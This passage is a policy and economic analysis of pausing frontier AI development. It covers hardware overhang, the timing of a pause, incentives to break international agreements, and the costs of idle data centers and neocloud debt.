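Gan acknowledges that the benefit of catching up quickly depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If it instead rose with the square of speed, a year at double speed would carry four times the step hazard of a year at normal speed. Developers who paused for a year and then moved at double speed for the next would make as much progress as in two normal years, but with twice the step hazard.

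Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study a similar trade-off for technology as a whole. They argue that stopping technological progress isn't safe if any risky technology already exists. Growth can bring protective technologies sooner, and it makes societies richer and more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

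However, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, they write that faster growth increases transition risk if the danger is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", meaning that it rises more than proportionally. Even then, they find that some growth is safer than none. Their argument counts against a permanent halt to all technology, but it applies less to a temporary pause in one technology while work on protective ones continues.

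How much the exception matters depends on how developers return to research. They don't have to catch up at all. A developer that starts *t* months late can repeat its old path exactly if it multiplies its old research share by:

e^(−Gt)

If a developer's compute grows at rate G during a pause of t years, its total grows by a factor of e^(Gt). The developer can then multiply the share it uses for research by e^(−Gt) and still have as much research compute as before the pause. If compute doubles every six months, e^(−Gt) is a quarter after one year, so a developer that used half its compute for research needs only an eighth. For example, a developer with 100 units before the pause would have 400 a year later. It could put 50 into research, as before, and reach every milestone exactly a year late.

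The next table compares this slow return with an immediate return to the old research share of one half. The middle column uses Gan's formulas. The last column changes only the assumption about speed and keeps the danger at normal speed the same.

| Twelve-month pause at the start | Catastrophe risk if step hazard is proportional to speed | Catastrophe risk if step hazard rises with the square of speed |
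|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | 75% |
| Nothing learned, old research share at once | 70% | 78% |
| Nothing learned, old path repeated | 76% | 76% |
| Research compute moved to safety, old share at once | 20% | 24% |
| Research compute moved to safety, old path repeated | 15% | 15% |

The overhang makes the pause harmful in one case, when danger rises more than proportionally with speed and nobody learns anything from the pause. With these inputs, the pause breaks even if doubling the speed roughly triples the monthly step hazard. Nobody has measured how the danger changes with speed, but it could plausibly rise that steeply, because a developer in a hurry has less time to study each model before training the next.

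A productive pause makes a much larger difference than either assumption about speed. But the last two rows depend on Gan's estimate of how productive safety research is. Gan fitted that estimate to another of the AI Futures Project's guesses, that a cap on risk could cut the 75% to about 40%. If safety research is much less productive than that, the results in the last two rows would be closer to those in the two rows where nobody learns anything.

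### An early pause or a late one?

Bostrom lists an overhang among more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. In that scenario, progress would be explosive after the pause, and people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker AI systems. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware and no government can control them. Bostrom considers many of the failures on the list quite plausible but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

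Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people alive today. Delay is bad for them because about 170,000 people die every day, and a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Even so, Bostrom's models often favor moving quickly to an AI that could be deployed and then pausing for a few months or years ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). During the pause, researchers could study the real system instead of guessing about it. Bostrom expects safety research to progress very rapidly for weeks or months, then fast for about a year, and then with diminishing returns.

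Gan's basic scenario favors an early pause because it assumes that safety research is equally productive at every stage and that its results stay useful for later models. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, and half of what people learn from early models stops being useful, the best time for a year-long pause moves from the start to month 9.2. But the risk of catastrophe is then 27% with the later pause and 30% with the early one, so the timing matters much less than whether developers use the year for safety research.

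A short pause near the end would also leave less time for hardware to accumulate. However, AI would be doing much of the research by then, so developers could more quickly use whatever hardware had accumulated.

Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause by a leading company that uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause ends by itself once a competitor catches up. A government ban or an international agreement can last much longer, and Bostrom worries that it might never end. An overhang could make an endless pause more likely, because officials who expect a dangerous jump in capabilities have a reason to extend the pause. Each extension would then make the expected jump larger.

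### The temptation to break a pause

The argument that a pause could be more dangerous than no pause is strongest when a long agreement collapses after letting hardware grow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published in July 2026, makes this argument against the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which holds back software while computing capacity grows. The "dry tinder" in the title is the data centers built while software is held back.

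From the plan's own figures, Forethought calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. It cites the project's estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, a surge of research in which AI improves AI, about five times faster:

By 2033: 5 × 5 = 25 times faster

By 2040: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster, or roughly 600

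A surge that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. On Kokotajlo's lower guess, a tenfold speedup for each hundredfold increase, the same surge would take about five weeks in 2033 and just under four days in 2040.

Both estimates go far beyond anything researchers have observed and assume that extra chips speed up every part of the work. If a tenth of the year's work consisted of training calculations and tests that nobody could shorten, the surge would still take at least five weeks. That is very fast, but it would give other governments more than a single day to react.

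Published but banned software methods would build up as well, and a country that broke the agreement could apply them all at once. More companies and countries would have enough hardware to try this as the 2030s went on.

Forethought argues that an overhang would make a pause unstable. If a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, it might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A government that feared a rival was about to start such a project would have a reason to start its own first.

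Gan's paper on agreements between countries adds the cost of monitoring to this problem. The longer a joint pause lasts, the faster a follower could catch up in secret, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. An agreement stops being worthwhile when that monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it would not be worth starting if monitoring cost twice as much.

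Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so it would have grown about ninefold by month 18.9. Plan A expects much slower growth after 2034. At the middle of its range, compute would take nearly five years to grow ninefold, about as long as the halt in frontier development planned for 2035 to 2040. But the plan would bring China's compute much closer to America's, and Gan finds that a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start of a pause.

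According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project is well aware of the danger and proposes to deter cheating by threatening to destroy a cheater's data centers. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centers, China could expect to lose its own in return. Fear of retaliation, which in nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent the first attack, could here prevent the punishment. American developers might also have already copied their models elsewhere. And China would have to destroy American chip factories and robots too, or the United States could quickly rebuild.

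The exchange might also leave China weaker. Each country would keep some chips in protected storage, roughly in proportion to what it had before the deal. Forethought calculates that destroying the rest would cut China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth. It suggests that AI systems could destroy the chips automatically when they detected a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a mistaken detection could wreck both economies before anyone could intervene.

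Whether this makes Plan A worse than no pause depends on what would happen without it. Forethought argues that if an intelligence explosion in 2030 were 99% likely to cause human extinction, a faster one in 2033 could hardly be much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the plan's hardware could make possible the explosion it was meant to prevent. A pause could do harm in this way, but only if chips were produced for many years and the agreement failed. Forethought is still sympathetic to Plan A overall.

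### Hold back the chips instead?

Forethought leans towards the reverse of Plan A. Governments would ban new compute and new chip factories and let developers improve AI slowly through better software. Less hardware would accumulate, so cheating would bring a smaller advantage and a collapse of the agreement would be less dangerous.

Its best argument is that limiting hardware is easier to reverse than letting it grow. Governments that limited hardware could allow construction to resume if they later needed more. But if they let hardware grow and later found that they couldn't control it, they would have to persuade owners to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world.

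This approach has drawbacks. Larger models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller ones that reach the same ability by reasoning in numbers people can't read. A secret project could also steal software improvements more easily than a data center full of chips. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, and thinks the AI Futures Project isn't sure either. But governments can start by limiting hardware while they find out, which seems a good reason to prefer it. A freeze would still leave today's chips in place, so it would limit the future overhang without removing the present one.

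### Lifting restrictions in stages

Governments could also leave the hardware in place and control how quickly developers return to research. Gan's formula gives the slowest sensible schedule, in which developers repeat their old path. On that schedule, after a one-year pause, the developer with 400 units would have 350 left to use for customers and safety research instead of faster progress.

However, the overhang never goes away on this schedule. As long as compute keeps doubling every six months, the developer could quadruple its research compute on any day by returning to its old share. The government could eliminate the overhang by letting the research share rise steadily from an eighth to a half over two years, but research compute would then grow eightfold a year instead of fourfold.

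The next table shows how fast research would go if the limits failed on the first day after the pause and developers put half their compute back into research. Speeds are multiples of the permitted pace. One column uses Gan's assumption that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, and the other uses the estimate Forethought cites.

| Pause and chip deliveries | Growth in compute | Research share that repeats the old path | Speed if limits fail (Gan) | Speed if limits fail (Forethought) |
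|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year, deliveries level | 1.7-fold | 29% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1 year, deliveries growing | 4-fold | 12.5% | 2 | 2.6 |
| 3 years, deliveries level | 3-fold | 17% | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 3 years, deliveries growing | 64-fold | 0.8% | 8 | 18 |

If the limits failed after a short pause, or one in which deliveries stayed level, the result would be serious but perhaps manageable. After three years of growing deliveries, developers would have to keep more than 99% of their compute out of research, and the government would have to enforce that limit against companies that could gain a great deal by breaking it.

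If the government staged the return but lost control late, the result could be worse than if it had never staged the return. If it let developers use their old research share immediately after a one-year pause, they would start at twice the normal speed. But they would reach the end of Gan's period only about five months later than without a pause, so by then they would have five extra months of hardware growth and be moving at about 1.35 times the normal speed. If the government instead kept them on their old path for 15 months and then lost control, they would go through the last and most dangerous part of the period at twice the normal speed.

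They would also have had several more months for safety research by then. If that research was as productive as Gan assumes, what they learned would more than offset the danger of the extra speed. If it had achieved little and speed was disproportionately dangerous, the failed schedule would have increased the risk.

Developers are unlikely to keep to such a schedule voluntarily. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three competing developers with three that follow a common rule. Each competitor gains from finishing first but counts only its own share of the danger it creates. In the paper's example, the competitors finish the period in 18 months, while the rule that best serves their joint interests would take 69 months. If only one developer slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way.

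A year's pause followed by a full repeat of the old path would take 30 months, long enough to always include at least one American federal election. The limits would be hardest to defend in the last three months, when AI was improving fastest and a company that broke them would be closest to winning. In Gan's scenario, about three quarters of the danger comes in those three months.

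## What would it cost to idle data centers or put them to other use?

At the end of 2025, the five leading frontier developers probably used about 3 million H100 equivalents for research, assuming they all split their compute between research and other uses as evenly as OpenAI did. Renting that much compute for a year would cost about $72 billion at October 2026 prices, which is roughly the value a one-year pause would waste if the chips sat idle. Companies could recover much of this by selling the compute to customers, but the extra supply would lower rental prices by an unknown amount.

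### Money spent, money owed and work lost

The cost of a pause is the value of the work the chips would have done. People often confuse this with two other costs that a pause doesn't change. Companies have already paid for the chips and buildings, and they owe interest, rent and some power charges with or without a pause.

Compared with carrying on as before, a company's loss is:

loss = lost profit + bills the work would have paid − electricity saved − income from other uses

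Suppose a company pays $80 a day to rent chips and $10 for electricity, and earns $100 from customers, for a profit of $10. If it has to switch the chips off, it loses its $10 profit plus the $90 in bills, minus the $10 it saves on electricity, which comes to $90 a day. If it can sublet the chips for $60 and still pays for the electricity, it loses $10 + $90 − $60 = $40 a day. The formula starts from profit because the $100 of revenue already covers the bills, so adding the bills to it would count them twice.

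Chips used for research don't bring in revenue yet, so a developer that stops its research loses no revenue that month and may save some electricity. It does lose the revenue it expected from next year's model. A pause could therefore ease a developer's finances for a while, provided investors kept funding it. In *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, Hsiao (2026) suggests that a coordinated slowdown could give AI companies "financial breathing room", because they have to fund one round of research after another while also securing hardware for their customers. Hsiao adds that public evidence doesn't show that this was why executives called for a slowdown in September 2026.

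Bills for rented compute can be very large. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, from December 2026 if SpaceX delivers on schedule. Anthropic's revenue was running at just over $65 billion a year in the summer, according to ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*.

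But developers may not have to pay for all of a long pause. According to a Taiwanese report, NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, Anthropic and Google can cancel their contracts with SpaceX on 90 days' notice once an initial period is over. If a pause outlasted the notice period, the loss could shift from the developer to its landlord. The Hindustan Times reports that some leases let customers cancel if a data center is late, but that doesn't help a customer whose chips are already running.

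Some data center owners could absorb the loss much more easily than others. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have invested $1.1 trillion since the boom began in 2023, according to *US $10 trillion AI infrastructure boom is cracking*, a report from Bulgaria's Fakti.bg. They also have other profitable businesses, some of which can use the chips. A neocloud has little besides its rental contracts, and it would still have to repay its lenders. Chip makers and construction companies have already been paid for the existing sites, so they would lose only future orders.

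The research firm Gartner, quoted by ITPro, expects companies that own significant AI infrastructure to earn less than half of AI revenue, with the rest going to companies that mostly rent. A developer that rents could therefore do fairly well by switching to serving customers, while the owner of its data centers struggled.

### What a day of idleness costs

One simple way to estimate the cost of an idle chip is to spread its price evenly over its life. A $35,000 chip loses $24 of book value a day if written off over four years, or $32 if written off over three. At a site with 100,000 of these chips, the loss is $2.4 million to $3.2 million a day, whether or not the chips run.

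Both assumptions are open to question. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H100s and H200s sold for roughly $25,000 each in early 2024, and a six-year life is now a common assumption. But the chip price excludes the building, the network and the power equipment. Epoch AI's estimate for the New Carlisle site, with everything included, is $35 billion for about 700,000 H100 equivalents, or $50,000 each.

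| Cost per chip | Written off over | Loss per chip per day | Loss per 100,000 chips per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | 3 years | $32 | $3.2 million |
| $35,000 | 4 years | $24 | $2.4 million |
| $35,000 | 6 years | $16 | $1.6 million |
| $25,000 | 6 years | $11 | $1.1 million |
| $50,000, including the site | 6 years | $23 | $2.3 million |

A six-year life for AI chips looked optimistic until recently. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the spring of 2026, reports that only months earlier financial analysts had criticized cloud companies for assuming one that long. Most people had expected rents for older chips to fall steeply, but rents rose. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* describes an October analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found rents 9% to 143% higher than a steady six-year decline would imply. Even the six-year-old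 A100 cost more to rent than it had in January. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, however, and a shortage keeps the value of old chips high only while it lasts.

None of the amounts in the table is a cost of pausing, because depreciation spreads past spending over later years and a chip loses the same book value whether it runs or sits idle.

Rent is a better guide than depreciation to the cost of idling a chip, because it is what someone will pay to use the chip now. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the price of completed rentals in mid-October at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53. At the lower price, an H100 earns $66 a day, at least twice the depreciation of a single chip on any of the assumptions above. Switching it off saves only about $2.60 a day in electricity, at 1.1 kilowatts per chip (the average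 for OpenAI's fleet) and an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

The owner of 100,000 idle H100s would lose about $6.3 million a day. If the owner found new tenants at a 23% discount, the loss would fall to $1.5 million.

Idling a data center costs society the value of the work it would have done, minus the value of the electricity and other resources the pause saves. Lost rent doesn't measure this cost, because the developer keeps the money its landlord loses. The work could be worth more than the rent, since people who use a better model often get benefits they don't pay for.

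The lost research could also be worth less than the rent on the compute. Developers use research compute partly to get ahead of their rivals, and much of the reward for being ahead is customers who would otherwise have paid someone else. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company spends astronomical amounts because its rival does, for shrinking relative gains. If they are right, a pause that binds every developer would waste less than the value of the rent. Stopping the research would also be a benefit if it was dangerous.

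### Could customers use the research chips?

Most of the hardware would work for other uses. Companies already use H100s for inference and for training small and medium-sized models, according to a Korean report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). But older chips may not suit the newest models. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz writes that GPT-5.5 can take in so much text at once that only Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have enough memory for it.

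The fast network that joins thousands of chips for training is less useful for inference, so an owner that switched a data center from training to inference would have paid for some equipment it no longer needed. But the opposite switch would be much harder, since a site built only for inference may lack the network connections for a large training run.

For most of 2026, it would have been easy to find customers for freed computing capacity. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring that customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. In April, Tunguz (2026) blamed the capacity shortage for outages at Anthropic and for OpenAI's decision to cancel some products. CoreWeave had raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three, and Bank of America expected demand to exceed supply through 2029. If developers had halted research then, they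 could have immediately used the freed chips to serve their own customers.

By November the market had weakened. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". In NOWnews' summary, an executive at an inference company said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Another executive had just signed leases for up to 20% less than the October average. The hourly price of a B200, a Blackwell chip, fell only 8.8% between November 8 and 24. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

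These falls came after a steep rise, so rents may still have been high by earlier standards. They also had causes unrelated to research. CafeF reports that new American restrictions on chip exports to some countries had left a surplus in certain markets, especially in Asia.

SpaceX's reported effort to re-lease chips used by Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of reselling a developer's compute. TMTPost's Chinese-language report, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, says that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s and that SpaceX is offering them for delivery in early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, roughly 23% below the going rate. At that price, all the chips together would earn about $2.2 billion a year. Neither company has confirmed the report, and SpaceX CEO Elon Musk has denied that Anthropic is leaving.

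The 23% discount, which seems severe for about 0.3% of the world's AI compute, doesn't show how customers would respond to a larger supply, because the chips are an older model and SpaceX is selling in advance in a falling market. SpaceX's $5 price is also slightly higher than the $4.56 that 정 gives for an H200 in early September. SpaceX cut its prices for small groups of Blackwell chips too, by 20% to 35%, but New Street Research, quoted by CafeF, thinks this only brought small customers' prices closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid.

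A pause that stopped research at all five developers would release about 60 times as much compute as SpaceX is offering. If those 3 million H100 equivalents joined the 13 million that were doing everything else at the end of 2025, the supply for other uses would rise by 23%. The effect on rents depends on how much more compute customers use when it gets cheaper. The next table assumes that all compute rents for $2.74 an hour before the pause, which is a simplification because many of Google's and Meta's chips are never rented out.

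| Extra use for each 1% price cut | Fall in rent | Yearly income from the research chips | Yearly income lost on all other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 34% | $48 billion | $106 billion |
| 1% | 19% | $59 billion | $59 billion |
| 2% | 10% | $65 billion | $31 billion |

In all three cases, the research chips would earn between two thirds and nine tenths of the $72 billion they were worth before. But if customers responded weakly to lower prices, chip owners as a group would lose more on their other chips than they gained, so they would do better to leave the research chips idle. A single developer would probably still sell, because most of the fall in price would hit other companies. For society, selling is better than idling in all three cases, because customers get more work done and keep the money that owners lose through lower rents.

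Long contracts would delay most of the losses on other chips. If demand kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would absorb the extra compute in less than three months, so the fall might also be brief. That growth was less certain in November 2026.

Gartner doubts that customers will spend enough to pay for the data centers companies have already planned. It calculates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue to cover announced spending, financing costs and a 12% return, but forecasts no more than $3.6 trillion of AI revenue for data centers through 2030. That gap would exist even without a pause, but it suggests a limit to how much research compute owners could switch to inference and still recover the cost of the hardware.

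### Would demand hold up without better models?

Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that a training pause would not materially slow growth. He expected customers to keep using current models. The asset manager Invesco, by contrast, thinks demand for compute depends on both better models and wider adoption, and that each reinforces the other. A lasting slowdown would threaten the first of these sources of growth. Newer models also tend to use more compute per task, because they reason at length or work through many steps, so a freeze would hold back that increase too.

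Rental prices give this view some support. Tunguz found that every major model release since September 2025 came before or at the same time as a jump in B200 rents. Those rents more than doubled in six weeks in the spring, from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour. But developers release major models so often that any jump in price is likely to fall close to a release. The chips were also scarce at the time, which would have raised rents anyway.

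Invesco still expected the September scare to be short-lived, partly because it thought today's models were useful enough to keep adoption growing. It also expected distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model to imitate a more capable one, to make the best current abilities affordable to more people. Some pauses would allow distillation, but a rule that developers use all their compute for outside customers would forbid it, because distillation is a form of training. Under such a rule, demand would depend more on companies finding new uses for the models they already had.

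MacCarthy and Klaus think those models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. They note that Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has leveled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. They would welcome a shift from training to inference, "where the revenue is in any case", but don't promise that it would work. Companies have begun limiting employees' use of AI and sending work to cheaper models. Goldman Sachs has banned non-engineering staff from using advanced AI tools.

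Brookhart's view is convincing for a pause of a few months, since customers take time to adopt the models they already have. Over several years, it would depend on whether adoption could keep growing without better models, and companies' current caution makes that doubtful. A company that paused alone would have a more immediate problem, because its customers could switch to a competitor's better model. A pause that covered every company would avoid this problem.

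### What would the rest of the economy lose?

There seems to be no published estimate of the economic output a pause would cost, but related figures give a sense of scale. In a November 2026 report cited by MacCarthy and Klaus, the Bank of England estimates that AI has added about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2024. Over nearly three years, that comes to roughly 0.3% to 0.5% of output. If AI has had the same effect in the United States, where output is about $35 trillion a year, it now adds between $100 billion and $175 billion a year.

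A shutdown that included inference would put all of that at risk, but a halt to research alone would reduce only the next year's gain. Losing that entire gain would lower American output by at most 0.2%, or $70 billion, after a year. The loss would probably be smaller, because companies would keep learning to use existing models.

The Bank of England's estimate covers models that already exist, however, and a pause would delay much better ones. If next year's models would have raised output by 5%, delaying them for a year would cost $1.75 trillion. Few people would call a 5% gain the most likely result, but the cost depends almost entirely on what the delayed models could do. So does the loss of benefits that output doesn't measure well, such as earlier cures for diseases. If developers partly caught up after the pause, the delay would be shorter and cost less.

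Lower investment could at first have a larger effect than slower productivity growth. Fakti.bg reports an estimate by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, that American spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $10 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year. If a pause led companies to cut a quarter of that spending, it would fall by about 0.9% of GDP a year, several times the loss from slower productivity growth. The estimate assumes companies carry out very large plans, but analysts at the research firm Bernstein consider only about 35% of planned American projects realistic.

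Output would fall by less than spending, because the United States imports many of the chips and servers. Some of the builders and electricians would find other work, though perhaps not quickly. Companies could also use the money they don't spend on data centers for something else, but they can't recover the computing time lost when chips sit idle.

Some of the canceled investment might have been wasteful. Paul Kedrosky, an analyst whom MacCarthy and Klaus quote, says of the AI companies that public opposition to data centers "might save them from themselves". In MacCarthy and Klaus's example, the industry plans 1,000 data centers when it can support only 100, and opposition stops some of the other 900. A pause could have a similar effect if it made companies cancel sites that would never have paid for themselves. It would help the owners of existing sites only by leaving them with fewer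 competitors.

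## Could a pause set off a credit crisis?

A pause could bankrupt some neoclouds, but it would cause a wider credit crisis only if the losses also crippled large lenders or the hyperscalers that buy most of the chips. Part of this process occurred in November 2026, when the bonds of CoreWeave, a large neocloud, fell to about 72 cents on the dollar. A week later, CoreWeave sought a $4.35 billion loan and lenders offered more than $10 billion, because the loan gave them a claim on chips that Meta had agreed to rent.

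### How companies pay for data centers

Hyperscalers can pay for much of their construction from the profits of their other businesses, but they now also borrow heavily. According to the German market report *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026), they had borrowed $296 billion in 2026 by early November. Gartner, quoted in IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026), expects companies to spend nearly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The borrowing equals about 30% of that spending, although some of the money probably went to other things.

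The simplest form of borrowing is an unsecured bond. If the borrower fails, lenders with a claim on particular assets collect from those assets first, and the unsecured bondholders share what is left. In April and June 2026, CoreWeave sold unsecured bonds that pay a little under 10% a year.

A loan secured on chips gives the lender more protection. The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta* describes one. CoreWeave sets up a separate company, which borrows money to buy chips for a data center in Georgia. Meta rents the chips, and its payments cover the interest and repay the loan over six years. If the payments stop, the lenders can take the chips. CoreWeave's credit rating is junk, but this loan was expected to get an investment-grade rating because Meta's rating is much better. Globes' *הימורים על פשיטת רגל*, an Israeli report, put the loan's expected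 yield at 7% to 7.5%, less than half the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds.

A separate company can also own the whole site and lease it to the company that will use it. Meta raised $27 billion for a data center this way in 2025, which kept the debt off its balance sheet. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Gartner* (2025), Meta paid about one percentage point more than it would have paid to borrow directly, or $270 million a year. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) describes how a smaller landlord, Applied Digital, sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds to build a data center for CoreWeave. Applied Digital's lenders depend on rent from CoreWeave, which in turn depends on rent from its own customers.

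Much of the money comes from private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than by banks or the public bond market. These funds invest mostly for insurers, pension funds and wealthy people. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 Nvidia announced a plan to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure with four large investment firms: Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield.

There seems to be no official total for all this debt, and company balance sheets leave out much of what separate companies borrow. According to *KI-Schulden* (2026), another German market report, the bond manager PIMCO estimates that the whole AI sector could borrow $300 billion to $570 billion in 2026, a wide range that suggests how little outsiders know.

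### CoreWeave's debts

CoreWeave discloses more than most neoclouds because it is publicly traded. In the third quarter of 2026, it reported revenue of $3.66 billion, operating income of $207 million, interest costs of $846 million and a loss of $709 million (CoreWeave, 2026).

These figures make CoreWeave's position look worse than it is in one respect, because operating income subtracts the loss in value of chips it has already bought. Excluding that loss and a few other items, CoreWeave earned $2.26 billion, or 2.7 times its interest bill. If its other costs stayed the same, revenue could fall by almost 40% and those earnings would still cover the interest.

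But CoreWeave also has to repay what it borrowed. It owed about $47 billion at the end of September, up from $35.6 billion three months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Nearly $11 billion of that falls due in 2027. At the third quarter's rate, CoreWeave would have about $5.6 billion a year left after paying interest, and it has $5.7 billion of unused credit. Together these would just cover the 2027 repayments if it bought no more chips.

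CoreWeave plans to buy many more. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $23.6 billion on buildings and equipment, while its operations brought in $5.6 billion of cash. Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026) reports that lenders on $41.6 billion of the debt can claim against CoreWeave as a whole. The separate companies therefore protect it from only a small part of what it owes. In November CoreWeave expected to receive about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the next three months, and its managers say its existing funding will cover its commitments for the next twelve months.

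### How could losses spread?

A credit crisis could start if AI developers expected to need less compute and stopped paying for some of what they had rented. Whether they could stop paying would depend on their contracts and the kind of pause. CoreWeave's customers have committed to $132.5 billion in future payments, provided that it delivers the service. If a pause only halted training, CoreWeave could still provide working chips, so its customers would presumably still owe the rent. If the government ordered CoreWeave to switch the chips off, it couldn't deliver the service, and customers might have a good argument for not paying.

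Some customers can also pay much more easily than others. Microsoft accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and could afford the rent through a long pause. OpenAI relies partly on investors who expect better models. If those investors stopped investing, OpenAI might have to renegotiate even a contract it wanted to keep.

For neoclouds to miss payments, lost rent would have to use up the margin between their income and their debts. Take one H100 equivalent and its share of a data center, which together cost $50,000 at the New Carlisle site. At October's rental price it would bring in $24,000 a year. Suppose running costs take 38% of that, as they do at CoreWeave, and the owner borrowed 80% of the $50,000 at 7.25% over six years:

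$24,000 rent − $9,100 running costs − $8,500 loan payments = $6,400

The rent could fall 27% before it no longer covered the chip's loan payments. Moving the five leading developers' research chips to other customers might cut rents by 10%, 19% or 34%, depending on how customers responded, so only the largest fall would cause a default. With a four-year loan, the rent could fall only about 13%, so a 19% fall would also cause a default. Long contracts would delay the losses, except on chips without a customer, which would earn nothing from the first day.

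The losses would then have to be large enough to endanger the lenders. If CoreWeave defaulted on all its debt and lenders recovered 40 cents on the dollar, they would lose about $28 billion. Large banks and insurers could absorb that if many of them shared it. The danger would be greater if neoclouds failed together, because their lenders would all hold the same kind of collateral and might try to sell it at the same time. Lenders that had borrowed to make the loans could then fail as well.

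A few things would slow the spread of a credit crisis. Many private credit funds don't let investors withdraw their money quickly, so the funds can wait for a better price before selling assets. Lenders who seize chips can rent them out as long as inference remains legal. A central bank can also lend to sound banks that are short of cash, although this wouldn't get bad loans repaid.

If lenders stopped making new loans, even companies that had not missed a payment would suffer losses. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November that the company would not raise more unsecured debt because the cost was too high. It can still borrow against contracts with financially strong customers, but each of these loans leaves fewer assets for its unsecured lenders to claim.

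If CoreWeave lost all its funding, chip orders would fall by less than one might expect. dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026) gives CoreWeave's planned capital expenditure for 2026 as $37 billion to $39 billion, about 4% of Gartner's estimate for the whole industry. Orders would fall a lot only if hyperscalers cut back too. They might do so because a pause had made buying more chips unattractive, even if every lender was still willing to fund them. A fall in orders for that reason would hurt Nvidia but wouldn't be a credit crisis.

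### Are hyperscalers safe?

Investors can buy insurance against a company's failure to repay its debts, in the form of a contract called a credit default swap. The price gives a rough measure of how much they worry about each borrower. If lenders would recover a share *R* of their money after a default, the chance of default implied by the price is approximately:

1 − e^(−price × years / (1 − R))

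On November 25, insuring $1 million of CoreWeave's debt cost $131,400 a year. With a 40% recovery, that implies a 67% chance of default within five years, close to the 68% that *KI-Schulden* reports. The same formula gives these figures for other companies, using prices from November 25, or November 20 for Alphabet:

| Company | Yearly cost of insuring $1 million | Implied chance of default in five years, 40% recovery | With 20% recovery |
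|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $131,400 | 67% | 56% |
| SoftBank | $50,100 | 34% | 27% |
| Oracle | $35,600 | 26% | 20% |
| Alphabet | $9,370 | 8% | 6% |

These percentages are poor forecasts because sellers of the insurance charge extra for taking the risk, and so few contracts trade that a handful of deals can move the price. In late November, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance that CoreWeave would go bankrupt by 2029 at only 28%, though that covers fewer years and a company can default without going bankrupt. The ranking of the companies is more reliable than the percentages.

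Oracle is the main hyperscaler at risk from a pause. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) lists it with CoreWeave among the heavily indebted companies whose default investors were insuring against by mid-October. Oracle's customers had committed to buy $664 billion of future services, according to the Software Strategies Blog. OpenAI, which rents from Oracle, could become a much less reliable customer if a pause drove its investors away. By weakening customers like OpenAI, a pause could seriously damage Oracle, which is much larger than CoreWeave. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft also rent compute to AI developers, but they would have far more income left if a developer couldn't pay.

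### The September scare

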